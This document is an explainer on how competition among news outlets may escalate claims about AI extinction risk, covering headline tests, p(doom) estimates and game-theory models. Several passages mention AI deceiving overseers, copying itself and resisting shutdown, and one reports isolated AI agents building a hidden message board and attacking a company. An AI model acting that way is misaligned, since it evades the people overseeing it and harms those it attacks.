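# Competition between news outlets and the escalation of claims about AI risk

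## What it means for a news claim about AI risk to escalate

News outlets compete for readers. In a common account of how they cover artificial intelligence (AI), an alarming headline draws readers, rival outlets answer with something more alarming, and the public ends up frightened of AI and badly informed about it. The communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a prominent critic of what she calls the "AI panic", gave a version of this account in Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*, writing that the public was getting a science-fiction version of the AI story. The account is plausible but hard to test as it stands, because coverage can become more extreme in several ways, some of which involve no wrongdoing by journalists.

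### Risks, probabilities and headlines

Journalists write about AI risk when hiring software discriminates against applicants, when criminals clone a voice to commit fraud, and when companies replace staff with software. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, sorted articles from six countries using a taxonomy that merges 56 earlier lists of AI risks, and found that socioeconomic and environmental harms were the most prominent. The most extreme claims concern extinction risk, the possibility that AI causes the death of all humans. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes the main ways researchers fear AI could lead to catastrophe. People could use AI to design biological weapons or cripple infrastructure. An autonomous system could deceive its overseers, copy itself and resist shutdown. AI could also begin improving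 AI faster than humans can follow, until its makers can no longer control it.

Researchers summarize their views on AI risk as p(doom), a person's estimate of the probability that AI causes extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, has given 10 to 20%. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, told Axios in 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". A 2023 survey of AI researchers produced a mean of 14.4% and a median of 5%, figures that a columnist repeats in The Spectator's *AI, not climate change, is the greatest threat to mankind* (2026). These estimates are for different things. People disagree about whether "doom" means only extinction or also includes a permanent loss of human control, and about whether the estimate covers the next decade or the next century. Some also assume that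 companies will build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, while others account for the chance that they won't.

A headline has little room for any of that, and the reporter who heard the qualifications may not be the person who writes it. Editors write most newspaper headlines, mostly because the headline has to wait until someone assembles the page, according to HeraldNet's *A few words about headline writing*. The Dispatch's *The Writer of This Article Also Wrote This Headline and That’s Rare* adds that the article's length and the page design constrain the wording. But on one desk at the US broadcaster NPR, reporters draft the headline and agree on it with an editor, as Castillo (2025) describes in *The anatomy of an NPR headline*. She notes that a headline usually communicates a single idea, while the article contains much more. Readers don't fully correct for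 a misleading headline. In the experiments of *The Effects of Subtle Misinformation in News Headlines*, such headlines affected what people remembered and inferred from factual articles.

Newsrooms no longer write every headline that appears on their stories. The Decoder's *Google AI rewrites news headlines for its Discover feed* describes a test in which Google's AI replaced publishers' wording. One site had warned readers not to expect Valve's Steam Machine, a gaming computer, to be priced like a console. Google's version was "Steam Machine price revealed", which was false. In January 2026, Android Authority's *Does this headline even matter?* reported that Google had decided to keep rewriting headlines on "trending topic" stories. In CJR's *The Identity Crisis Coming for News SEO* (2026), Shelby Blackley, who manages search traffic for The Athletic, described a feeling of losing almost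 all control. Readers should therefore check who wrote an alarming headline about AI before blaming the outlet.

### Scoring the strength of a claim

Claim strength is how much a statement asserts. For a statement about risk, it has four parts: how severe the harm is, how probable it is, how soon it would come, and how certain the statement sounds. Probability and certainty are easy to confuse. "I'd guess 10%" and "the data establish 10%" give the same probability, but the second sounds much more certain.

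| Score | Severity | Probability | How soon | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Harm to individuals, such as fraud | Under 1% | More than 50 years away | A guess |
| 2 | Lasting harm across a society, such as mass unemployment | 1% to 50% | 10 to 50 years | A hedged estimate |
| 3 | Deaths in the millions | 50% to 90% | 2 to 10 years | A flat statement |
| 4 | Extinction | Over 90% | Under 2 years | An established fact |

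Suppose that in 2026 an expert says, "My guess, based on little evidence, is that there is a one-in-ten chance that AI causes a disaster killing millions by 2060." Each of three invented headlines strengthens one part of this claim and leaves the rest unchanged.

| Text | Severity | Probability | How soon | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The expert's statement | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| "Expert guesses at one-in-ten chance AI wipes out humanity by 2060" | **4** | 2 | 2 | 1 |
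| "Expert guesses at one-in-ten chance of AI disaster killing millions by 2030" | 3 | 2 | **3** | 1 |
| "One-in-ten chance of AI disaster killing millions by 2060, research proves" | 3 | 2 | 2 | **4** |

Escalation is a rise in the strength of a claim, whether from source to headline, from one outlet to the next, or over time. Scores for features such as severity and timing only rank claims, so adding them up would be meaningless, because nobody knows how many steps of severity equal one step of timing. A claim has clearly escalated when at least one score rises and none falls. If an editor changes "millions" to "humanity" but also moves the date later, to 2100, the result is mixed. Where a text gives no probability or date, the cell for that score should stay empty.

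Researchers have applied a narrower version of this idea to health news. *Semi-Supervised Exaggeration Detection of Health Science Press Releases* (Wright and Augenstein, 2021) sorts claims into four levels of strength: no relationship, correlation, conditional causation ("might cause") and causation. A press release exaggerates if its main claim is at a higher level than the claim in the paper's abstract. In 663 pairs of press releases and abstracts, 144 press releases exaggerated the claim, 113 downplayed it and 406 matched it. Most therefore kept the original strength, even though the pairs came from earlier studies of exaggeration. These four levels are not enough for forecasts about AI, because disputes over those forecasts are seldom about correlation and causation.

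Certainty is probably the hardest part to score. Counting hedges such as "may" and "possibly" captures only some of it. In *Measuring Sentence-Level and Aspect-Level (Un)certainty in Science Communications* (Pei and Jurgens, 2021), trained annotators rated the certainty of scientific findings. The correlation between their ratings and the number of hedges was 0.55, so hedges account for only about 30% of the variation. For example, "Further research is necessary to understand whether this is a causal relationship" clearly expresses uncertainty but contains no hedge word. Pei and Jurgens split certainty into aspects, including the probability of the finding, the conditions under which it holds, and how the writer frames it ("we suspect" against "we conclude"). They also found that news stories described findings with *less* certainty than the abstracts did, the opposite of what the escalation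 account would predict.

A claim can get weaker and then stronger as it spreads. *Modeling Information Change in Science Communication with Semantically Matched Paraphrases* (Wright, Pei and colleagues, 2022) follows a finding that linked higher magnesium intake to lower risks of stroke, heart failure, diabetes and death. A news story suggested only that magnesium-rich foods may have health benefits, which is vaguer and more hedged, though it hints at causation where the paper reported an association. On Twitter the finding became "Magnesium saves lives".

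### Exaggeration, selection and source drift

A headline in 2026 may be stronger than one in 2022 for three quite different reasons.

*Exaggeration* is escalation in which the journalist asserts more than the source did. The Spectator's column appears to contain an example. The columnist reports Amodei's 25% correctly, but also remarks that no climatologist has ever claimed a one-in-four chance of nobody being alive in 2040, which implies that someone in AI has. Amodei's figure did not specify extinction or a date. The columnist then describes the survey's median as a one-in-twenty chance of losing all humanity "very soon", but the researchers had answered a question about the next hundred years that counted permanent disempowerment along with extinction. Detecting exaggeration requires the original words, preferably the full interview or paper, and a score for both texts.

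*Selection* is escalation in which every report is accurate but outlets pick the strongest claims available. The computer scientist Yann LeCun has put p(doom) below 0.01%, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the field of AI safety, has put it above 95%, so an editor can make an article more frightening by quoting a different person. Comparing each article with its source will never reveal selection, because each article reports its source accurately. Detecting it requires comparing the reported claims with everything else experts said in the same period, to see whether the reported claims are stronger.

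*Source drift* is escalation in which the experts or the evidence have changed and the coverage follows. A record of the sources over time, such as the same survey repeated every year, would be evidence of it. Axios reported that AI had made large leaps within a single year in autonomy, cyberattack capability and the ability to speed up AI research, which is a good reason for an expert's estimate to move. But Axios also noted that influential figures had voiced such odds for years, so a change in expert opinion cannot fully explain the surge of attention in September 2026, when Anthropic researchers' extinction warnings reached a mass audience.

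These routes can reinforce each other. An expert who notices that reporters quote only the strongest statements has a reason to make stronger ones, so selection can produce what looks like source drift. Comparing what experts tell reporters with what they say in anonymous surveys would help distinguish the two.

### Sensationalism, hype and moral panic

Critics of AI coverage use several other terms, such as sensationalism, that do not mean the same thing as escalation. Sensationalism is choosing or presenting news to arouse emotion, whether or not the news is accurate. A picture of a menacing robot above a sober article on biased hiring software is sensational, but it does not make the article's claim any stronger. A committee could also make a strong claim, such as a prediction of extinction, in unemotional prose.

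Hype usually runs toward optimism. Nieman Lab's *How uncritical news coverage feeds the AI hype machine* uses the word for coverage that industry sources lead and that takes their claims about the technology at face value. Guides to AI journalism mostly address this problem. *Eighteen pitfalls to beware of in AI journalism* draws its list from more than 50 articles in five publications, and the faults fall into four groups:

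- false comparisons between AI and humans, including robot pictures and language that attributes agency to software;
- hyperbole and incorrect claims, including claims that a cited study does not support;
- reliance on company spokespeople as if they were neutral;
- missing or buried limitations, including accuracy figures without any margin of error.

One example is a CNN article on AI that diagnoses disease. Its headline was about AI matching medical specialists, but the study had also found that fewer than 1% of papers on such tools followed robust reporting practices. Leaving that finding out of the headline made AI look better, not more dangerous. Still, a reader who believes that software acts on its own initiative will more readily believe that it might act against us. The guide's only remark about extinction is that wide discussion of it overshadows present problems such as bias.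 That objection is about how attention is divided, so it would hold even if every article on extinction were accurate.

Sociologists use "moral panic" to mean a public reaction out of proportion to the threat. Using the term requires knowing the size of the threat, and for extinction risk nobody has a count to compare the reaction with. Weiss-Blatt's Techdirt article *The AI Doomers' Playbook* shows the difficulty. It accuses the technology critic Tristan Harris and two co-authors of escalating the AI panic with "overdramatic" lines in a New York Times opinion article, such as "We have summoned an alien intelligence". The lines may be overdramatic, but the newspaper printed what the three had written, so any exaggeration came from them and not from the reporting.

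### Some hard cases

In May 2023 hundreds of AI scientists and executives, including the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, signed a one-sentence statement that began "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". The headline "AI leaders call extinction risk a global priority" would report the most severe harm on the scale without exaggerating, since the statement gives no probability or date and the headline adds neither. It could still be part of a pattern of selecting severe claims, but one headline isn't enough to show that.

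An accurate quotation can still change a claim, and sometimes exaggerate it, by leaving out a probability or a condition. The headline "AI could kill millions, expert warns" leaves out the expert's one-in-ten guess. Read literally, "could" is weaker than "one in ten", since it would also be true at one in a million. Whether readers take it as stronger is an empirical question, so it is sensible to record the number as missing and classify the case separately from exaggeration. Cutting a condition is worse, because it turns a conditional forecast into an unconditional one. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who has since joined its board, wrote in a passage that Axios quotes in full that *if* we build superintelligence without more robust alignment, he expects that "we will permanently lose control of it". Those last words would still be an authentic quotation if printed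 alone, but readers would not see the condition.

A reader can understand an accurately reported number differently from the speaker without the claim having escalated. Axios explains that inside a laboratory, a p(doom) of 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty, while an outsider hears it as a passenger would if Boeing's head of safety gave those odds for the next generation of aircraft.

A headline can distort a claim by understating it as well as by inflating it, as "Researchers discuss AI's future" would if an editor printed it over a warning of mass death. NPR's public editor judged that a 2024 piece on Robert F. Kennedy Jr.'s nomination as health secretary was too soft, headline included. Castillo notes that the headline matched the tone of the article, which left Kennedy's flawed views on health science until late. The Chicago Tribune's famous 1948 error, "Dewey defeats Truman",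 also accurately summarized the story beneath it, according to HeraldNet, but the story was wrong. Both headlines would pass a check against their own articles, so the comparison has to be with the original source.

### Extreme compared with what

A reader's disbelief is a poor test of whether a headline exaggerates. Many people find the idea of AI killing everyone absurd, and they tend to count any headline that contains it as an exaggeration. By that test, an outlet that quoted a warning correctly would score worse than one that left it out. Events that readers find unbelievable can also happen later. The Spectator, drawing on reports by OpenAI and independent investigators, recounts that in July 2026 about 1,200 AI agents that should have been isolated from one another built a hidden message board, exchanged 70,000 messages and attacked a real company. A reader in 2022 would have taken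 this account for fiction.

It works better to compare the report with its source, and the source with the evidence. The second comparison is much harder for extinction risk, where informed people's estimates differ by a factor of thousands, but a reporter can still tell readers how wide the range is and what a given estimate is based on. Shakeel Hashim, a journalist who at the time worked for Tarbell, a nonprofit that funds AI reporting, said in Filan's *38.4* (2025), a podcast interview, that journalists were right to be wary because technologists have so often promised to change the world and failed. He objected to treating talk of human-level AI as marketing when the researchers sincerely believe it. A commenter on *The case for journalism on AI*, a post by another Tarbell employee, described the standard well, writing that an article arguing for runaway AI progress by 2027, or one arguing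 that it is all nonsense, could easily be excellent, and that the failing lies with writers who give no reasons for their stance.

Some critics think the press has instead underplayed AI risk. CNN (2023) complained that news organisations had treated the extinction statement as "just another headline", that some major outlets left it off their homepages, and that the mood resembled the first weeks of the pandemic. The newsletter suggested that the apocalypse sounded too much like a film to take seriously. The Spectator's columnist made the same complaint on 4 September 2026, days before the Anthropic warnings. By an admittedly unscientific count, British media ran 156 articles on hosepipe bans in one weekend and gave a few paragraphs to a drone that had chosen its own target and killed three civilians. Hashim blamed a shortage of money and staff, and *The case for journalism on AI* cites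 his estimate, from around the start of 2025, that the world had only about 20 full-time AI journalists. Tarbell exists to pay for more such journalism, so this claim comes from an interested party, though the shortage is believable.

Outlets can publish too few articles about AI and still escalate the claims in those they do publish, so the complaints of thin coverage and of escalation can both be correct. *The case for journalism on AI* names click-driven revenue as a reason why outlets neglect in-depth reporting on AI, and in the escalation account the same incentive makes the reporting shrill.

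### The argument in five steps

Put in order, the escalation account runs as follows.

1. Stronger headlines win more readers.
2. Competition between outlets turns this advantage into pressure to strengthen claims.
3. Scientists, press officers, reporters and editors can easily strengthen a claim on its way to print.
4. Coverage of AI risk therefore grows more extreme.
5. Readers become more worried and worse informed.

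The first step is often treated as common sense. "People are naturally inclined to engage more with threatening news", the journalist Matthew Hutson remarked in Freethink. The second doesn't follow from the first alone, because an outlet that raises false alarms may gain clicks but lose subscribers. The fourth could be true even if the first three were false, because source drift alone would produce it. In that case, it would be a mistake to blame competition. The fifth combines two effects that don't always occur together. Someone who learns from an accurate article that the median AI researcher in a survey gave a 5% chance of extinction or something comparable may well become more worried, but is also better informed.

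## Whether stronger headlines win more readers

A news site can find out which of several headlines for an article draws more readers by using software to show each visitor one at random. Since only chance decides who sees which headline, the groups of visitors are alike on average, and a difference in clicks too large to be luck must come from the headlines. The usual measure is the click-through rate, the number of clicks divided by the number of times the headline appeared on a screen.

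The best-known tests come from Upworthy, a US site founded in 2012 that became famous for clickbait. *Exaggerated and Questioning Clickbait Headlines and Their Influence on Media Learning* describes clickbait as short, often sensational text that entices people to click and does not summarize the article accurately. One early success, according to *When curiosity gaps backfire*, was a video of a speech about family that drew 17 million views after its plain caption was replaced with "Two Lesbians Had a Baby and This is What They Got". *The Upworthy Research Archive* (Matias, Munger and colleagues, 2021) made 32,487 of the site's experiments public. The experiments date from January 2013 to April 2015, so they are not direct evidence about today's AI coverage.

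### The effect of one negative word

In *Negativity drives online news consumption*, Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues (2023) used the archive to test whether negative words attract clicks. They fixed their hypotheses and methods using a small part of the data before getting access to another 22,743 experiments. Removing tests that did not vary the headline left 12,448 experiments, with 53,699 headlines, about 205 million views and 2.8 million clicks.

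A program counted the words in each headline that appear on a standard list of negative words, the most common being "wrong", "bad" and "awful". The statistical model compared headlines for the same story, to separate the effect of negative wording from the appeal of the story itself. It also adjusted for the headline's length, its complexity and the age of the site.

In a headline of average length, about 15 words, each additional negative word raised the click-through rate by 2.3%, while each positive word lowered it by 1.0%. These are relative changes to a small number, since on average only 1.39% of views led to a click. At that rate, a headline seen by 100,000 people would get about 1,390 clicks, and an extra negative word would raise the total to about 1,422.

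An editor running a single test could not see an effect of this size. The average headline in the data had about 3,800 views and 52 clicks, so one negative word added roughly one click, while luck alone would typically move the total by about seven. Other differences in wording can matter far more. For a story about a girl's reaction to some cartoons, a headline ending "It Still Crushed Me" had a click-through rate of 1.10%, and one that called her words "Incredibly Troubling" had 0.66%. Both headlines contain exactly one word from the negative list, but they differ by 440 clicks per 100,000 views, though some of that gap is probably luck.

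The finding has held up in two checks. Matias (2024) reported that 22% of the archive's tests, those from June 2013 to January 2014, may not have assigned visitors to headlines at random. The most likely cause was a cache, a service that stores copies of web pages, which seems to have shown everyone the same headline until the stored copy expired. When Robertson and colleagues dropped the suspect tests, their results barely changed.

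The other check concerned the word list. Upworthy objected that a headline with negative words isn't necessarily negative, citing "5 times Jimmy Carter proved the haters wrong". Reiss and Roggenkamp (2025), in *A Comment on "Negativity Drives Online News Consumption"*, answered this kind of objection by having two large language models judge the meaning of each headline. Negative headlines still drew more clicks, but positive ones no longer drew fewer.

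Other researchers have found effects in the same direction. *Linguistic effects on news headline success*, which compares 24,333 pairs of Upworthy headlines, found that negative emotion words raise clicks, as do longer headlines and pronouns such as "I" and "they". *Negativity and Identity Language Have Additive Effects on Online News Consumption*, an analysis of 43,932 headlines, found that the effects of negativity and of words that refer to social groups add together.

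### Fearful headlines

Among negative emotions, a warning about AI appeals mostly to fear. Robertson and colleagues measured fear, anger and sadness separately, using a dictionary that links words to emotions. The table gives the effect of increasing each kind of word by one standard deviation, a typical difference between headlines, and the equivalent in clicks at the average click-through rate.

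| Kind of word | Change in the odds of a click | Clicks per 100,000 views |
|---|---|---|
| Negative (all) | +1.5% | +21 |
| Sadness | +0.7% | +10 |
| Anger | No clear effect | – |
| Fear | −0.7% | −10 |
| Positive (all) | −0.8% | −11 |
| Joy | −0.9% | −12 |

The researchers had predicted that fearful and angry words would attract clicks. Fearful words instead reduced them slightly, and the result for anger was too uncertain to rule out a small effect. This fits poorly with the escalation account, which depends on frightening headlines in particular winning readers. Either way, an effect of ten clicks in 100,000 views would matter little to an editor.

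Fear may matter more when people decide what to share. Robertson and colleagues suggest that people click in private but share in public, where they consider how they will look. *Negative online news articles are shared more to social media* reports that users were 1.91 times as likely to share links to negative articles, based on 95,282 articles from four news sites. The study compares different articles, so differences in the events they cover may explain part of the gap. *When Fear Backfires* describes an experiment in which frightened participants said they wanted to share more threatening messages, but wrote shorter summaries of them and finished sooner.

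None of this measures how strong a claim is. "One-in-ten chance of AI disaster killing millions by 2030" is a stronger claim than the same headline with 2060 as the date, but a program that counts negative or fearful words would score the two the same. Every test also compares headlines for the same story, so it can show whether harsher wording helps a given article, but not whether an article about extinction draws more readers than one about biased hiring software.

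### Readers of other outlets

The strongest evidence against the premise comes from *Rethinking the Negativity Bias Online*, which combines more than 150,000 headline tests from 398 news platforms around the world. Negative wording had no average effect on engagement, but the effect varied greatly between platforms. Fearful language and hedging also had no detectable effect once the analysis controlled for several dozen other headline features. The hedging result gives editors no commercial reason to delete "may" from a headline. It is the closest these studies come to a test of claim strength, since deleting the word makes a claim sound more certain.

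Five further experiments, with 8,369 participants, examined the cause of the variation. Some participants imagined they wanted credible news and others imagined they wanted entertainment, and they rated how likely they were to read articles under headlines of differing harshness. One headline was "NASA Details Upcoming 2028 Mission to Mars in Public Briefing", and a harsher version was "Critics Slam NASA's Reckless Mars Plan Amid Public Anxiety". People who wanted credible news tended to see negative language as an attempt to manipulate them and became less willing to read, even on important subjects. The same language could make articles more appealing to people who wanted entertainment.

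This would reconcile the two large studies if Upworthy's visitors mostly came to be entertained, which is plausible, but nobody measured it at the time. It also means the same alarming headline about AI could gain readers for an entertainment site and lose them for a financial newspaper.

Simple wording seems to win clicks more dependably. *Reading dies in complexity* (Shulman, Markowitz and Rogers, 2024) analyzed more than 30,000 headline tests by The Washington Post and Upworthy and found that readers preferred simpler headlines. Its measure of complexity combined the use of common words, formality, readability and character count, according to The Journalist's Resource. In a follow-up experiment, members of the public paid more attention to the simple headlines but journalists did not, so editors may misjudge what their readers want.

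A preference for simple headlines could still lead editors to escalate claims by accident. The easiest way to simplify "Expert guesses at one-in-ten chance of AI disaster killing millions by 2060" is to cut the guess, the odds and the date, which are most of what made the claim modest.

### The missing test on AI stories

No published experiment appears to have measured clicks on AI risk headlines. The closest study is *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), which tested messages about AI on 1,063 respondents to see which could mobilize the public. Risks to jobs and to children had the most potential to do so, and existential risk, the category that includes extinction, came last in every demographic group. If clicks followed the same pattern, an outlet seeking more readers would write about unemployment and chatbots that harm children, which are less severe than extinction. But a message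 that doesn't move someone to political action may still make them curious enough to click, so the result is suggestive at best.

Environmental news is another useful comparison because it also involves forecasts of large-scale harm. Sinclair Lab, a research group, rewrote environmental headlines to emphasize either a crisis or an opportunity. Both versions made people more willing to read and share than the original headlines did. The crisis version increased sharing and real donations to charity the most, but it also made people worse at remembering peripheral details. Editors can therefore attract more readers by emphasizing opportunity instead of crisis, at least on environmental topics.

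### Clicks, trust and return visits

Even a reliable gain in clicks would not show that an outlet had taken readers from its rivals. Upworthy ran its tests on people who were already looking at its pages, and some of the 32 extra clicks may have come from people who would otherwise have opened another Upworthy story. Measuring competition would require following readers across outlets.

Robertson and colleagues also found that click-through rates fell steeply as Upworthy aged. One standard deviation of site age lowered the odds of a click by about 27%, compared with the 1.5% gain from a standard deviation of negative words. They suggest that the site's style worked best while it was new to readers. The decline affected Upworthy's headlines in general, so it does not show that negative words became less effective. Other publishers also widely copied the style until Facebook changed its algorithm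 to show fewer such headlines.

In *TEA-Time*, Parikh, Levin-Konigsberg and colleagues (2026) caution more generally that a randomized trial measures an effect at the time of the trial. They tried two methods of using Upworthy results from one date to estimate effects at another, and one produced systematic errors even within the archive's roughly two years. Applying those results to AI headlines more than a decade later is a much larger extrapolation. Readers may also tire of repeated alarm. *The Paradox of Negative News* proposes that people pay more attention to negative news at first, but accumulated exposure may lead them to avoid it.

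Readers seem to react badly to some kinds of clickbait but not others. The Engaging News Project's *clickbait headlines* describes a 2016 experiment with 2,057 US adults that compared traditional political headlines with questions and with "forward-reference" headlines, which hint at something the article will reveal. Readers reacted more negatively to the questions and expected less of the articles, according to *Readers perceive question-based headlines more negatively, study shows*, but they judged forward-reference headlines no differently from traditional ones. Neither style necessarily exaggerates, so the perceived manipulation in *Rethinking the Negativity Bias Online* is better evidence that an overheated headline reduces trust, though it concerns harsh language rather than false claims.

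Lost trust would matter most to outlets that depend on regular readers, and more outlets now do. Axios' *Small publishers hit hardest by search traffic declines* (2026) reports that news sites have partly made up for lost search traffic with readers who come directly or move between pages on the site. Chartbeat's *Five lessons from a year's worth of audience data* found that 8% of first-time visitors who viewed one page came back within a week, compared with 22% of those who viewed two. Chartbeat sells audience analytics, and people who open a second page were probably more interested from the start, but the figures show that few casual visitors become regular readers.

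For a rough calculation, suppose that all 1,390 people who click on a headline are new visitors who read one page, and that 8% return once. If a negative word brings 32 more clicks but readers feel misled, the return rate would have to fall to about 5.6% to cancel the gain within a week. Over a year, or if some of those readers would have become subscribers, a much smaller fall would be enough. The headline tests count clicks but not later visits, so an editor can't use them to find out whether such a fall occurs.

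The premise that stronger headlines win more readers is therefore weaker for AI risk than common sense suggests. Negative wording can probably gain an outlet a few percent more clicks if its audience wants entertainment, but probably not if its audience wants reliable information, and it may drive those readers away. Nobody has shown that raising the severity, probability, imminence or certainty of a claim about AI wins clicks. The premise could still hold for the choice of story, if people would rather read about extinction than about hiring software, but the one AI-specific test of themes doesn't support that idea.

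## Whether competition between outlets rewards exaggeration

An outlet that gains readers with a strong headline may lose them again when its rivals use strong headlines too. The second premise of the escalation account is that outlets push one another into strong headlines even when all of them would do better with plain ones. A small model with invented numbers shows how this could happen.

### Two outlets and a hundred readers

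Suppose two outlets share 100 readers, and each chooses a plain or a strong headline for the same story about AI risk. If they choose alike, each gets 50 readers. If they choose differently, the outlet with the strong headline gets 70 and the other gets 30. A strong headline also reduces trust in the outlet that runs it, which the outlet considers as bad as losing 10 readers. The table shows one outlet's net result for each pair of choices.

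| | Rival's headline is plain | Rival's headline is strong |
|---|---|---|
| **Own headline is plain** | 50 | 30 |
| **Own headline is strong** | 70 − 10 = 60 | 50 − 10 = 40 |

The strong headline brings an outlet 10 more readers than the plain one, whatever its rival does. Both outlets therefore choose it and get 40 readers each, although two plain headlines would have given them 50 each, a situation game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma. Neither editor can fix this alone, because an outlet that returns to a plain headline while its rival keeps the strong one gets only 30.

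In this model, competition causes the exaggeration. A company that owned both outlets would have 100 readers with plain headlines and 80 with strong ones, so it would print the plain ones.

A strong headline gains an outlet 20 readers whichever headline its rival chooses, so it helps only if the outlet loses fewer than 20 readers through lost trust. If it loses 25, a strong headline leaves it with 45 readers instead of 50 against a plain rival, and 25 instead of 30 against a strong one, so both outlets stay plain. A gain of 20 readers is also a generous assumption. If the 2.3% gain in clicks that Robertson and colleagues found for a negative word carried over to a choice between two outlets, the readers would split about 50.6 to 49.4, and losing a single reader's trust would outweigh the gain.

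Outlets also compete every day, which gives them a reason for restraint that is absent in a single round. An editor who breaks a run of plain headlines gains 10 readers today, but loses 10 readers on every later day if the rival then switches to strong headlines for good. An unspoken truce could therefore hold between two outlets. It becomes fragile with more outlets, because any one of them can break it and each has more to gain by doing so. If a strong headline has a weight of 7 and a plain one a weight of 3, which reproduces the 70 to 30 split, the only outlet with a strong headline among ten would attract 7/34 of the readers, or about 21% instead of 10%. That would roughly double the outlet's audience, compared with a 40% increase when there are two outlets.

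Claims keep escalating only if this step repeats, which can happen if readers get used to the stronger headlines. When both outlets routinely write that AI could kill millions, such a headline no longer stands out, and the readers split evenly again. A headline about extinction now attracts 70 readers and loses another 10, and both outlets adopt it for the same reason as before. Each is left with 30 readers, then with 20 after a further step. In this model the race continues until the outlets have no readers left, so the model must be missing something. Probably each further step loses more trust than the last. If the first step loses each outlet 10 readers, the second 15 and the third 25, the outlets take two steps and stop, with 25 readers each. Severity also can't go beyond extinction, so after that outlets can only present the disaster as more probable, sooner or more certain.

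### The highest of a hundred estimates

A second illustration concerns selection. Suppose experts' p(doom) estimates centre on 5%, the median in the 2023 survey. Because a probability can't fall below zero, the spread is easier to describe in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds. A probability of 5% means odds of 1 to 19, which gives log-odds of −2.94. Assume the estimates follow a bell curve on this scale with a standard deviation of 1.5. About two-thirds of the experts then give a figure between 1% and 19%. The average is roughly 10%, below the survey average of 14.4%, so the assumed spread is probably not too wide.

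The highest of ten draws from a bell curve is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, and the highest of a hundred is 2.51 above it. For ten experts, the log-odds are therefore −2.94 + 1.5 × 1.54 = −0.63. This gives odds of e^(−0.63) = 0.53, or a probability of 0.53 / 1.53 = 35%.

| Experts asked | Standard deviations above the middle | Log-odds | Typical highest estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
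| 1 | 0 | −2.94 | 5% |
| 3 | 0.85 | −1.67 | 16% |
| 10 | 1.54 | −0.63 | 35% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.82 | 69% |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.92 | 87% |

A reporter who asks ten experts and prints the highest estimate will typically print a figure near 35%, and one who does the same with a hundred experts will typically print a figure near 70%. Both quote their expert accurately, but readers who take the figure for the view of experts in general will overestimate it by a factor of 7 in the first case and 14 in the second. The two figures differ only because the reporters asked different numbers of people. Among the hundred experts, two or three would put the risk above 50% and about 14 would put it below 1%. A reporter who wanted to reassure readers could just as accurately quote the lowest estimate, about 0.1%.

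The expert who says 70% may have the best judgment of the hundred, but giving the highest estimate is not evidence of that. Readers need to know how many experts the reporter asked and what the median estimate was.

This kind of selection can produce a trend. If the number of experts willing to state a p(doom) grows from ten to a hundred, the highest available figure doubles while the typical expert's opinion stays at 5%. Someone comparing headlines across the years could easily mistake this for source drift. Competition adds to the effect by widening the search. Ten outlets that each interview ten different experts have together interviewed a hundred, and the most striking answer makes an exclusive, while the median can't because every outlet can quote it.

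### Forecasters who gain from publicity

Experts may adjust their forecasts to get noticed instead of simply stating what they believe. Laster, Bennett and Geoum (1999) argued this about economists in *Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts*. In their model, employers pay forecasters partly for accuracy and partly for publicity, and only the forecasters who turn out to be right share the publicity.

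Suppose, as an extreme case, that forecasters care only about publicity, which is shared equally among those who predict correctly. They all agree that growth will be 2% with a probability of 60%, 3% with a probability of 30%, and 4% with a probability of 10%. If 100 forecasters all predict 2%, each has a 60% chance of a hundredth of the publicity, or 0.6% on average. One who switches to 4% alone has a 10% chance of getting all of it. Forecasters keep switching until 60 predict 2%, 30 predict 3% and 10 predict 4%, when each can expect 1% of the publicity whichever figure they predict. Their published forecasts then differ widely, although they all believe the same thing. When employers also pay for accuracy, the forecasts move closer together, and the outliers come from the people whose pay depends most on publicity.

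Laster and colleagues tested this on 1,197 forecasts of US economic growth that a newsletter published between 1976 and 1995. Independent forecasters, who get free advertising from press mentions, differed from the consensus by an average of 0.82 percentage points. Forecasters at industrial companies, who work mainly for their own managers, differed by 0.37 points. The type of employer explained only about 10% of the variation. Standing out also reduced accuracy. Only one of the 38 firms with long records beat the consensus over the whole period.

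Ashiya (2009), in *Strategic Bias and Professional Affiliations of Macroeconomic Forecasters*, examined 26 years of Japanese growth forecasts and also found that research institutes, which had the most to gain from publicity, made the most extreme ones. Trading companies, which used forecasts for internal planning, made the least extreme predictions for the year ahead, and their errors were smaller. The research institutes had the largest errors, but not by a statistically significant margin. They also tended to be more optimistic than other forecasters, while the independent forecasters in the American data showed no consistent lean toward optimism or pessimism. A wish for publicity therefore seems to produce unusual forecasts, but not necessarily pessimistic ones.

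The model doesn't fit p(doom) neatly, because its forecasters get publicity by being right occasionally, and nobody could get publicity for having correctly predicted extinction. Laster and colleagues mention an alternative that fits better, the "Rolodex hypothesis", in which a forecaster becomes known for an extreme view and journalists call whenever they need someone to express it, whether or not it has ever proved correct. This would reward Yann LeCun's confidence that AI is safe as well as Eliezer Yudkowsky's confidence that it is not. Laster and colleagues did not test the idea, and nobody appears to have tested it on AI researchers. Doing so would be hard, because an expert who sincerely holds an unusual view and one who exaggerates it for publicity would say the same things in interviews.

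### Rivals who check each other

Economists have traditionally expected competition to make news more accurate. Gentzkow and Shapiro (2008) partly defend this view in *Competition and Truth in the Market for News*, arguing that competition is good at limiting distortions that outlets or governments want but less reliable when readers themselves want the distortion.

The check works through reputation. Readers can't judge a report before reading it, and often can't afterwards. In a town with only one newspaper, readers have nothing to compare a false story with. If a second paper contradicts the story, they learn that one of the two is unreliable, and the contradiction may show which. In 2004 CBS broadcast a report on George W. Bush's service in the National Guard that relied on forged documents. Conservative blogs exposed the forgery, and ABC was among the first large outlets to pick it up.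 CBS apologized on air and dismissed or pushed out several of those responsible.

Those blogs hardly competed with CBS for viewers. Gentzkow and Shapiro therefore distinguish competition for customers from competition over information. The second requires only that two outlets cover the same events and that some of one outlet's audience hear what the other reported. Even a critic with a small newsletter can discipline a large newspaper this way if bigger outlets take up the criticism.

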